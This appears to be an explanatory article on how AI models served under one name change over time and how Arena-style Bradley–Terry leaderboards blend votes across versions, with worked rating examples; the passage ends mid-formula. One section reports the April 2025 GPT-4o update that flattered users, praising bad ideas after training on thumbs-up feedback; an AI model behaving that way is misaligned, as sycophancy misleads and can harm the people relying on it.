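# Rating and comparing AI models that change under the same name

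## What a model name refers to and how the system behind it changes

Most people who use a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text) use it as a service. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google names the model, runs it on its own machines, and answers requests sent to that name. Other people then publish results under the name, such as a score on a set of test questions, a rank on a leaderboard where visitors choose between pairs of answers, or the result of a safety audit. Each result describes the system that produced the answers during the test. The company can later change or replace that system and keep the name. People still cite the old results, which may describe a system that nobody can use any more.

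*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers, researchers and regulators all rely on a model name continuing to refer to the same system. Developers don't want their applications to break without warning. Researchers want to repeat an experiment and get the same result. Regulators assess a system once and then assume that the company keeps serving it. None of these groups has a practical way to check whether the system has changed.

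Users mostly complain that a model "got worse", but the system may or may not have changed. If it has, it may be better, worse, or better at one task and worse at another. Users may also judge a system differently even if it hasn't changed, because they now bring harder tasks, have seen a stronger rival, or have grown tired of it. Distinguishing these cases first requires knowing what "the system" includes.

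### From a request to an answer

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, introduces GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship of a family of three models that also includes Terra and Luna. When a programmer puts a question to Sol, their software sends the question and a model name over the internet to an address at OpenAI, and the answer comes back the same way. The address and the name together make up the endpoint. Much the same thing happens when someone types into ChatGPT, except that the app fills in the name.

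OpenAI's machines then look up the name. The programmer may have written "gpt-5.6", which is an alias, a name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. This alias currently leads to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation. The programmer can instead ask for a snapshot, a version with its own dated or numbered name, which the provider presents as fixed. In 2023, OpenAI advised users who wanted stability to ask for gpt-4-0314 instead of the generic gpt-4 and promised that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", as quoted in a post in the developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

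The date in that older name distinguished it from later versions, since any new version from OpenAI would carry a new date. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI still describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", but the only name on the list is gpt-5.6-sol, which has no date. It may well refer to a fixed model, but the name alone isn't enough to tell.

The next step is to assemble the input, which usually contains more than the user's question. The system prompt comes first. It is a block of standing instructions from the provider or the app's developer, and users normally don't see it. In a longer conversation, the input also includes the earlier turns. The request also has settings, either chosen or default. One of the most important is the reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it starts on the answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this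 setting ranges from "none" to "max" and defaults to "medium". A program called a router then assigns the request to a machine.

On that machine, the software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines them with the weights, the numbers set during training, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Filters may check the text or the calculation along the way. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, and can intervene in sensitive domains.

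The serving stack is everything in this chain apart from the weights: the system prompt, settings, routing, filters, number precision and hardware. A test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 suggests that it can greatly affect a model's score. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The benchmark's organisers use a deliberately plain harness, the program that passes moves and observations between the model and the game. This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history grew past 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output, when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised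 old history instead of deleting it.

OpenAI prefers the higher figure, while the benchmark's organisers prefer a plain harness because they think it makes comparisons fairer and shortcomings easier to see. Whichever setup is right, the score nearly tripled even though the weights were the same in both runs. A benchmark result applies to a model together with its settings, either of which can change.

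### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model's answers to the same question can vary from one request to the next, so a user who gets two different answers is usually seeing this variation rather than a change in the system. Any attempt to detect a real change has to allow for this variation first.

Most of the variation is deliberate. The software doesn't always pick the token with the highest score; it draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is

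P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Take a case with just two candidates, scored 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of about 73% and the second about 27%. At T = 0.5 the split is roughly 88 to 12, and as T approaches zero the first token wins every time. So at T = 1 the less likely token turns up in more than a quarter of requests. Every later token depends on the ones before it, and two answers that part ways at the fourth word can end up in quite different places.

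Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it, because the scores themselves also vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of additions per token, and the order in which a chip performs them can depend on factors unrelated to the question.

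One such circumstance is which other requests a server processes in the same batch. Servers batch requests to save time. Chauvin and colleagues explain that most of the low-level routines involved give the same result if the same batch is run again, but users cannot control whose requests share their batch. Successive requests may also run on different chips with different software. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities it returned. (A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token, and some endpoints report it.) The values fluctuated around a steady average. Such differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can determine which one is chosen, and the text then diverges just as it does with random sampling.

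Two differing answers are therefore very poor evidence that a system has changed. Detecting a change requires comparing the distribution of answers the system gives now with the distribution it gave before. Under Chauvin and colleagues' strict definition, two endpoints are equivalent only if their responses follow the same distribution for every possible prompt. They count any systematic departure as a change, whether it comes from new weights or new chips, since either could spoil an experiment.

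This definition separates noise from change sensibly, but it has a slightly odd consequence. A provider might serve a model on two types of chip whose outputs differ a little, then move a third of the traffic from the first type to the second. Each machine still behaves as it did before, but the distribution of answers users receive has shifted, so by the strict definition the endpoint has changed.

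### New weights under an old name

The simplest way for a provider to change a system is to move an alias. OpenAI offers programmers an alias that is meant to be moved, chat-latest. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), in June 2026 it pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, the one for quick replies, and OpenAI updated it on 24 June. OpenAI moved it again on 7 October, by which time the alias was described as following the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying customers. OpenAI moved it once more on 24 November, when the *Changelog* added that the "underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated". A program that requested chat-latest throughout would have used different models without any change to its code.

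Users of chat-latest get fair warning that the model can change, since "latest" is in the name and the changelog records the dates. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for serious applications and offers the alias to people who want to try out improvements for chat. Users can't easily go back to an earlier version. The alias's documentation page includes the standard text about locking in a version, but the only snapshot it lists is chat-latest itself.

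A version number can make a name more confusing, because it suggests that the name identifies one model. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, four weeks after the original release. The earlier version stayed in service in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer professional tasks. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for the update, labels the new version "August" and the earlier one "July", after their months of release.

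So a subscriber could ask the same question in a chat window and in Codex and get answers from two different models, both correctly named GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the split by describing the new version as "optimized for everyday chats". It gives shorter, more direct answers with less formatting, and offers a correction when simply agreeing wouldn't help. The announcement limits this version to the Chat part of ChatGPT, which implies that programmers who asked for gpt-5.6-sol kept the July model. The split makes sense, because people who run a coding agent for hours have built their habits around its behaviour and gain little from a more concise conversational style.

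OpenAI mentions training the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic role-play with users it believes to be under 18, so its weights, and not just its system prompt, must differ from the July version's. The published comparisons don't help much in judging how large the difference is. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, August Sol gave answers with at least one factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced for quick replies. The system card's tables on disallowed content and health also compare August Sol with older Instant models and have no column for July Sol. These are the natural comparisons for a ChatGPT user, but someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July can't use them to check whether the result still holds.

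Several of the card's tables list GPT-5.5 Instant in three columns, for the original, the May update and the June update, and the three versions have different safety scores. OpenAI also warns that figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may not match the figures published at launch. Two system cards can therefore give different scores for the same model name without either being wrong.

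An April 2025 update to GPT-4o that went wrong shows what "further training" involves. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and by the following spring OpenAI had released five major updates to it under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Developers train a base model on good example responses. Then they have it answer many prompts, score those answers with several reward signals, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The choice and balance of signals shape the model's behaviour. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Combined with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

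OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users found that the model now praised bad ideas, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT had referred to the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a changed system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, the version a user got presumably depended on which server handled the request.

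The episode also shows why it is useful to separate whether a system changed from whether it improved. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users in a trial of the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A model that looked like an improvement in a quick comparison could look like a mistake after a weekend of use by a large share of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

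### Old weights, served differently

Editing a system prompt takes minutes, much less time than training a new version. Providers do both to adjust tone, fix an embarrassing habit, or save money on long answers. After a prompt edit, the user sees the same model name and can notice the change only through the answers.

In some cases the provider's own management may not have known about a change. In 2025, modified system prompts reached people using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X in three separate incidents. Chauvin and colleagues cite these incidents as a security concern. They note that, according to explanations from xAI's side, rogue employees caused two of them and a bad update caused the third.

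A much milder edit can also measurably reduce quality. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, because its newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to ramble. Part of it read "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure their effect, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The company removed the instruction on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

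Changes in number precision are harder to tie to a specific case. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. A provider can round the weights to 8 or even 4 bits, which is called quantization, and the memory they need shrinks in proportion. For example, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4. The model then fits on fewer chips and costs less to run. The rounded weights are different numbers, but they come from the same training run, so it makes sense to count precision as part of how a provider serves a model. The model's name doesn't show its precision, and rounding may not change a given answer at all. Chauvin and colleagues list unannounced quantization among the things that providers might do to save money, but they don't name a provider that has done it.

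The trade-off is more visible with reasoning effort. Longer reasoning generally gives better answers, but it costs the provider more and makes the user wait longer. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes worked so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic said its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and a much shorter wait at medium effort. Users could switch back, but most didn't. Many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

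OpenAI made similar changes to GPT-5.6 Sol that July, with less notice and under the same name. The Decoder reported that subscribers had been complaining that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, used up their allowance much faster than GPT-5.5. Thibault Sottiaux, the company's head of core products, then wrote on X that his team was experimenting with different reasoning efforts, or "juice values" in OpenAI's jargon, especially where several agents work together. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had briefly reduced the reasoning in a test and had since restored the original value. At about the same time, the company cut the context limit, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Programmers who reach GPT-5.6 Sol through the API, the interface for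 software, use the same model name but have a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, according to the model's documentation page.

A provider can also send a request to another model altogether. Sometimes the user chooses this. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and they inconvenience some harmless users too, so OpenAI offers a button to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. (It also says that it will keep reducing the burden on harmless users, which amounts to notice that the filters around Sol will change while the name stays.)

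At other times the user finds out by accident, if at all. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, customers who had selected GPT-5.6 Pro reported that a technical field in ChatGPT's data read "gpt-5.5-mini". Another participant maintained that OpenAI makes such switches on its servers without notifying the user's software. Someone replying on behalf of "our team" wrote that account activity can lead to temporary limits on some models, even for paid subscribers. Forum posts are weak evidence and don't show how common the practice is, but if that reply came from OpenAI, the company has acknowledged a mechanism for such switches.

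Rerouting is hard to classify as either a change to the weights or a change to the system around them. It changes only the rule in the serving stack that decides which model handles a request. Both models stay the same, but the user gets answers from different weights.

Finally, faults can change the system behind a model name. Providers rework their infrastructure constantly, because small savings per request add up over many requests. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations "at every major layer of our stack". Every such change can introduce a fault that makes the answers somewhat worse without stopping the service.

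Anthropic had three infrastructure faults at once in the late summer of 2025. It runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for equivalent quality on all of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's analysis. The first fault, a routing error linked to the context window, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips, corrupted token generation in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third came from a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. It disrupted the step that finds the most probable next tokens, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

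Asking for a fixed version would not have helped, because the fault was in a part of the system that the version name does not specify. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on Anthropic's status page, lists the API among the affected services, along with the Claude app and Claude Code. It says the problem with Sonnet 4 began on 5 August, about a month before the company opened an incident. Anthropic says the symptoms differed between platforms and the reports did not point to a single cause.

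On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had taken earlier steps, and users noticed that it was forgetful and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It says the change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and that two unrelated experiments hid the problem from its staff.

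This bug overlapped with the lower reasoning effort, and the instruction about short texts followed soon after. For a user of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code who kept the default settings, Anthropic's dates give the following sequence:

| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning-history bug | Length limits in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | high | no | no |
| 4–26 March | medium | no | no |
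| 26 March–7 April | medium | yes | no |
| 7–10 April | high | yes | no |
| 10–16 April | high | no | no |
| 16–20 April | high | no | yes |
| After 20 April | high | no | no |

That makes five distinct configurations in under seven weeks, and Anthropic reports no change to the weights in any of them. The API was unaffected throughout, so someone monitoring Opus 4.6 through it would have found no change and could have wrongly concluded that Claude Code users were imagining the changes they noticed.

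### Announced and silent changes

Whether the provider announced a change matters a good deal when interpreting a score. A silent change here means one to the weights or the serving stack that the model name doesn't show and that users didn't hear about beforehand. The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol kept the name but wasn't silent, because OpenAI published an announcement and a system card that day. OpenAI did update GPT-4o silently. It later admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

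Infrastructure faults almost always go unannounced, because the provider can't announce what it hasn't noticed. Companies also tend not to announce small experiments, because warning people about a test may influence how they respond to it. Even when a company announces a change, users may miss it. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, it explained the change in a dialog inside the program and later added notices at startup, but many users still experienced it as an unexplained decline.

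Users also tend to suspect bad faith when a company says nothing about changes to a model. Anthropic denied in both 2025 and 2026 that it ever deliberately degrades its models, and in its incident report it specifically ruled out doing so in response to demand. No evidence from either episode contradicts this. But the denials concern only motive, and the users who complained that Claude had got worse were right that something had changed.

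The public record leans towards cases in which such complaints were right, because companies write post-mortems when they find a fault and have less reason to publish when they investigate and find nothing. It therefore doesn't show that such complaints are usually right. Anthropic's engineers say that the early reports in March 2026 were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and that neither internal use of the product nor their evaluations reproduced the problems at first. If the people who run the system can't tell for weeks whether it has changed, an outsider with a handful of disappointing answers is much less able to tell.

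Because OpenAI eventually published the dates of the changes, someone who collected answers from GPT-4o in ChatGPT during April 2025 can now divide them at the 24th and the 28th, and set aside those from the days of the rollout and the rollback. If OpenAI had restored the old version without comment, the answers from that weekend would be mixed with the rest under the same name.

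## Ratings that assume a model never changes

A leaderboard can also mix the answers of two systems under one name. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known leaderboard that ranks models by votes. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By early 2024 it had collected more than 240,000 votes and leading developers cited it widely, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024) by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues.

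No visitor compares all the models, and some pairs are rarely compared, so Arena needs a statistical method to combine the votes into one scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one fixed strength and calculates the probability that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. This works well as long as the strengths don't change.

### How votes become ratings

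The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the method in the late 1920s to rank chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and researchers have since applied it to wine tasting, university rankings and animal behaviour, among other things, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each model *i* has a strength *π_i*, a positive number, and the probability that a voter prefers model *i* to model *j* is

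P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

So a model with three times its opponent's strength wins three votes out of four. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess by setting the rating R_i = 400 · log₁₀(π_i) + c. The constant c is arbitrary, because multiplying every strength by the same number changes none of the probabilities. In terms of ratings,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

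A lead of 400 rating points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 200-point lead means winning 76% of the votes, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57%.

Nobody observes the strengths directly, so the leaderboard has to estimate them from the votes. Let *w_ij* be the number of votes in which *i* beat *j*, and *n_ij* the number of votes between the two. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of all the single votes:

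L = ∏ P(i beats j)^(w_ij),

where the product runs over all ordered pairs of models. This is the likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the strengths that make it as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L = Σ w_ij · [log π_i − log(π_i + π_j)].

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one strength leaves log L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each *π_i* is zero. The strength *π_i* appears in a "log π_i" term once for every vote that *i* won, and in a "log(π_i + π_j)" term once for every vote that *i* took part in, whether it won or lost. Writing *w_i* for its total number of wins, this gives

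w_i / π_i − Σ_j n_ij / (π_i + π_j) = 0,

and multiplying by *π_i* gives

w_i = Σ_j n_ij · P(i beats j).

The left side is the number of votes the model actually won. The right side is the number it should have won, given the fitted strengths and the opponents it met. The fit chooses ratings so that these two numbers agree for every model at once. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, proves that a simple procedure of repeated adjustment reaches the one solution, as long as a chain of wins leads from every model to every other. (A model that had won all its votes would break the chain, and its rating would be infinite.)

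The formula only allows for wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar leaderboard for questions about scientific literature, gets the same effect by entering every vote twice and splitting the ties evenly between the two sides. In both cases *w_i* includes half of the model's ties, and the condition is unchanged.

This derivation doesn't use the dates of votes, so shuffling the dates on a leaderboard would not change any rating. The fitted ratings depend only on the number of votes between each pair of models and each model's total wins. For example, suppose one voter prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If all three had voted the other way, each model would still have one win, and the ratings would be the same.

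If a model doesn't change, a vote from last year is as informative as one from this morning, so the leaderboard can use all the votes to get precise ratings.

### One rating for two systems

The fitting condition also determines the rating of a model that changes. Suppose a model's opponents all have ratings fixed at 1000. For its first 8,000 votes, it performs like a 1200-rated model and wins 76.0% of them, or 6,078. The provider then silently replaces it with a weaker version, which performs like an 1150-rated model and wins 70.3% of the next 2,000 votes, or 1,407. Together, the two versions have 7,485 wins in 10,000 votes, all recorded under one name.

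The fitted rating is the one at which a model would be expected to win 7,485 of these votes. It is about 1189, which is close to the average of the two versions' ratings, 1200 and 1150, weighted by the number of votes for each, but is not the rating of either version that voters saw.

The confidence interval doesn't show that the model has changed. With N votes and a win rate p, the standard error of the rating is 173.7 / √(N · p · (1 − p)), where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Here that comes to 4 points, so the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way, from 1182 to 1197. It excludes the model's current strength and narrowly excludes its old strength. The interval accounts only for random variation in the votes and assumes that the model's strength was the same for all of them.

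More votes do eventually pull the rating down, but they also narrow the interval:

| Votes since the change | Fitted rating | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1200 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 1189 | 8 |
| 8,000 | 1174 | 6 |
| 30,000 | 1160 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1153 | 2 |

The rating takes about 30,000 votes after the change to fall to 1160, and the interval still excludes the true value of 1150. The interval would first reach 1150 at roughly 250,000 total votes, by which time the provider may well have replaced the model again. The delay grows with the number of votes the old version had collected. If that number were 80,000 instead of 8,000, the rating would need 300,000 new votes to reach 1160.

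The 10,000 votes are enough to reveal the drop. Someone who knew the date of the change could fit the two periods separately and get ratings of about 1200 ± 9 and 1150 ± 17, which do not overlap. The single fit misses the drop because it doesn't use the dates.

The error also spreads to other models. Suppose a new model is compared only with the weakened version and wins half of the votes. Both models have a true strength of 1150. But the fitting condition requires the new model's expected wins to equal half of its votes, so it must get the same rating as its opponent, 1189. The leaderboard would then predict that the new model beats an accurately rated 1150 model 56% of the time, although the two are equally strong.

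In practice a newcomer is compared with many opponents, which reduces the error. If half its votes came from comparisons with the changed model and half from comparisons with opponents rated 1000, and the changed model's rating stayed at 1189, the newcomer would be rated about 1172. If the provider had instead improved the model without announcing it, all these errors would be reversed, and the model's rating would be too low, as would the ratings of newcomers compared only with the improved version.

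### Why Chatbot Arena gave up Elo

Arena used the Elo system before it adopted the Bradley–Terry model. Elo adjusts ratings after each comparison, so recent results count more. The research organisation LMSYS launched the site in May 2023 with a post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that ranked the models by Elo rating. Vicuna-13B, an open model that LMSYS had helped to develop, came first with a rating of 1169.

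The ratings were unstable. LMSYS first tried to tune the size of the adjustments so that established ratings would hold steady while new models could still climb quickly. It then settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders, running the Elo calculation on each, and combining the results. This steadied the ratings but discarded the order of the votes, which Elo needs to track a competitor whose strength changes, so in practice the leaderboard was already treating its models as fixed.

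In December 2023 LMSYS officially switched to Bradley–Terry ratings. Its *Chatbot Arena* update that month justified the change by two differences from chess. LMSYS had the full history of votes in one place, so it didn't need a method that players around the world could update game by game, as chess federations do. And unlike chess players, who get better or worse, most of the models on the site were static, because their weights were public and LMSYS could run them itself. The new ratings were very similar to the old ones on average, and the order hardly changed. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which had been too wide and now reflected how many votes each model had.

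LMSYS recognized a weakness in this argument, warning that proprietary models running on their owners' servers might not be static and that "their behavior can change without notice". It said it tried to request fixed versions where it could. The five highest-rated models in the table that accompanied the announcement were all proprietary, so the warning applied to the models that most readers cared about.

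*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) sorts the 129 models that appeared on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024 by whether the name referred to a fixed version. For 106 of them it did, because 73 had published weights and 33 were dated snapshots. The other 23 had names that could refer to a changing system, such as undated aliases, consumer chatbots, and models that search the web. About 30% of the votes involved at least one of these 23. The leaderboard gave each of them a single strength, though some may not have changed, or not by enough to matter.

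### The March and June versions of GPT-4

When LMSYS adopted the new method, it also decided to list versions of a proprietary model separately, so that the ratings would better fit the assumption that a model's performance doesn't change. Until then it had combined all votes for OpenAI's GPT-4 into one entry. The entry covered both gpt-4-0314, from March 2023, and gpt-4-0613, from June, because the alias LMSYS was using had switched from the first to the second on 27 June.

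Rated separately, the March version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. The 49-point gap means voters should prefer the March version 57% of the time. The result surprised LMSYS, but many users had been wondering since the summer whether GPT-4 had got worse, and the gap seemed to support their suspicion.

LMSYS offered three possible explanations. Voters may have preferred the March version. The site's users, the questions they asked and the way they voted may have changed around July, so that the two versions were tested under different conditions. Or the comparison may have been unfair because the March version was no longer on the site when many newer models arrived, so voters never compared it with them.

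The third explanation is a little odd because it implies that the Bradley–Terry model, which LMSYS had just adopted, might fail. If the model is right, it doesn't matter which opponents a competitor meets, because the fitting condition takes their strength into account. Meeting fewer opponents makes a rating less precise but doesn't push it up or down.

OpenAI also updated GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, at about the same time, and its two versions had almost the same rating, 1106 for the earlier one and 1112 for the later. This is some evidence against the idea that a change in the voters lowered the scores of every model that arrived after June, but it isn't conclusive, because a real improvement in GPT-3.5 Turbo could have hidden such an effect.

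LMSYS then put the March version of GPT-4 back on the site, where it could collect new votes, including some from direct comparisons with the June version. After 1,000 new votes, LMSYS described the March version's performance as still robust. But 1,000 votes determine a rating only to within about 20 points either way at best, so this early result couldn't establish whether the true gap was 49 points or much less.

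The evidence was clearer by late March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had just taken first place from GPT-4, as The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) also reported. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* listed GPT-4's March version at 1185 after 33,499 votes and its June version at 1158 after 51,860. With so many votes, chance is unlikely to explain the March version's remaining 27-point lead. But the lead had shrunk by nearly half, and now implied that voters would prefer the March version 54% of the time instead of 57%.

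So voters preferred the older version, but probably by less than the first figures suggested. Bradley–Terry blends old and new votes for the March version just as it blends two versions of a model, so the figure of 1185 still includes votes from before July 2023. The new votes alone may have shown an even smaller gap. The rest of the original 49 points could have come from the change in voters and questions, the different opponents, or both, and we can't tell which from the totals. There is no sign that OpenAI altered either snapshot while it was on Arena. A new system prompt or output limit would probably have changed the length of a model's answers over time, but Chen and colleagues found only small trends in length for these two.

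### How Arena treats updated models today

Arena still fits the Bradley–Terry model and assumes that AI models are static, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate such rankings. Since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to votes from match-ups that appear very often, and in May 2026 it added corrections for two biases it had found in votes from a new source. None of these adjustments takes account of when a vote was cast. Arena also counts votes involving retired models, because those votes still help to determine the strength of the remaining models.

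Arena therefore deals with changes mainly by deciding which votes belong under which name. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many names that are more specific than the providers' own. In February 2026, for example, Arena added gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210, which adds a date to one of OpenAI's moving aliases. If OpenAI later points the alias to a newer model, the old votes can stay under the dated name.

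Many names also include part of the serving stack. The ending "xhigh" or "max" gives the reasoning effort, and gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness) is a separate entry for GPT-5.6 Sol running inside Codex. Arena tested the image generator Seedream 4 through both its developer, ByteDance, and the hosting company fal.ai, and listed the versions separately because the hosting differed.

Arena doesn't name model versions consistently. In March 2026 it added the date 20260207 to the name of an older version of xAI's image generator grok-imagine-image, and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone who noted the score of grok-imagine-image in February would now find a different system under that name on the leaderboard. In August, Arena added deepseek-v4-pro-high-20260813 to one leaderboard and, five days later, deepseek-v4-pro-high to two others. The names don't show whether these are the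 same version. The entries for GPT-5.6 Sol specify its reasoning effort but not whether it is the July or the August model.

Arena took a different approach with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which it had listed since 10 June 2026. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, a US export-control order forced the model offline days after its launch, and it came back on 1 July with a new safety filter. On 12 July Arena recalculated the model's scores on four leaderboards, for coding, images, documents and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena's changelog doesn't include a reason, but the new filter is the obvious one because it arrived on that date. In terms of the worked example, Arena fitted the second period on its own and accepted a less precise rating to get one that described the current system. The main text leaderboard, which had also included the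 model since June, wasn't among the four.

Arena can split its record of votes this way only if it knows when the model changed. The date of Fable 5's return was public. But Anthropic can also adjust the model's safety classifiers at any time, so The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls any score that includes them "a moving target". If Anthropic adjusted them without announcing it, Arena wouldn't know where to split the votes.

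Arena's formal rules are strictest about releases. Providers often test models anonymously on the site before launch, and some publish a score early. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it has been evaluated again. Arena labels the score of an anonymously tested model "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version.

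These are good rules, but they cover only the change from the tested model to the released one. The policy has no similar rule for changes after release, so a provider that alters a listed model under the same name doesn't have to tell Arena, and the old votes continue to count.

The policy also lets Arena retire a model when a newer version in the same series is available, which makes sense when votes are scarce and most visitors want to try new models. The drawback, which LMSYS ran into with GPT-4, is that the retired model collects no new votes, so comparing it with the newer version relies increasingly on votes from different periods and against different opponents.

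### The limits of separate ratings

Even when a leaderboard separates two versions correctly and neither changes, their ratings poorly predict how often people would prefer one to the other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single strength, which fixes the odds even between competitors that have never met. If A's odds against B are two to one, and B's against C are three to one, then A's odds against C must be six to one. Bakshi and colleagues had reason to expect this rule to fail for close relatives. Suppose someone has to choose between a recording of a symphony and a quite different piece of music. The choice is largely a matter of taste, so a slightly better recording of the symphony would change few people's choices. If the choice is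 between two recordings of the same symphony, the small difference in quality is nearly all there is to judge, and the better one should win much more consistently.

To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier *k* to the formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k · (s_i − s_j),

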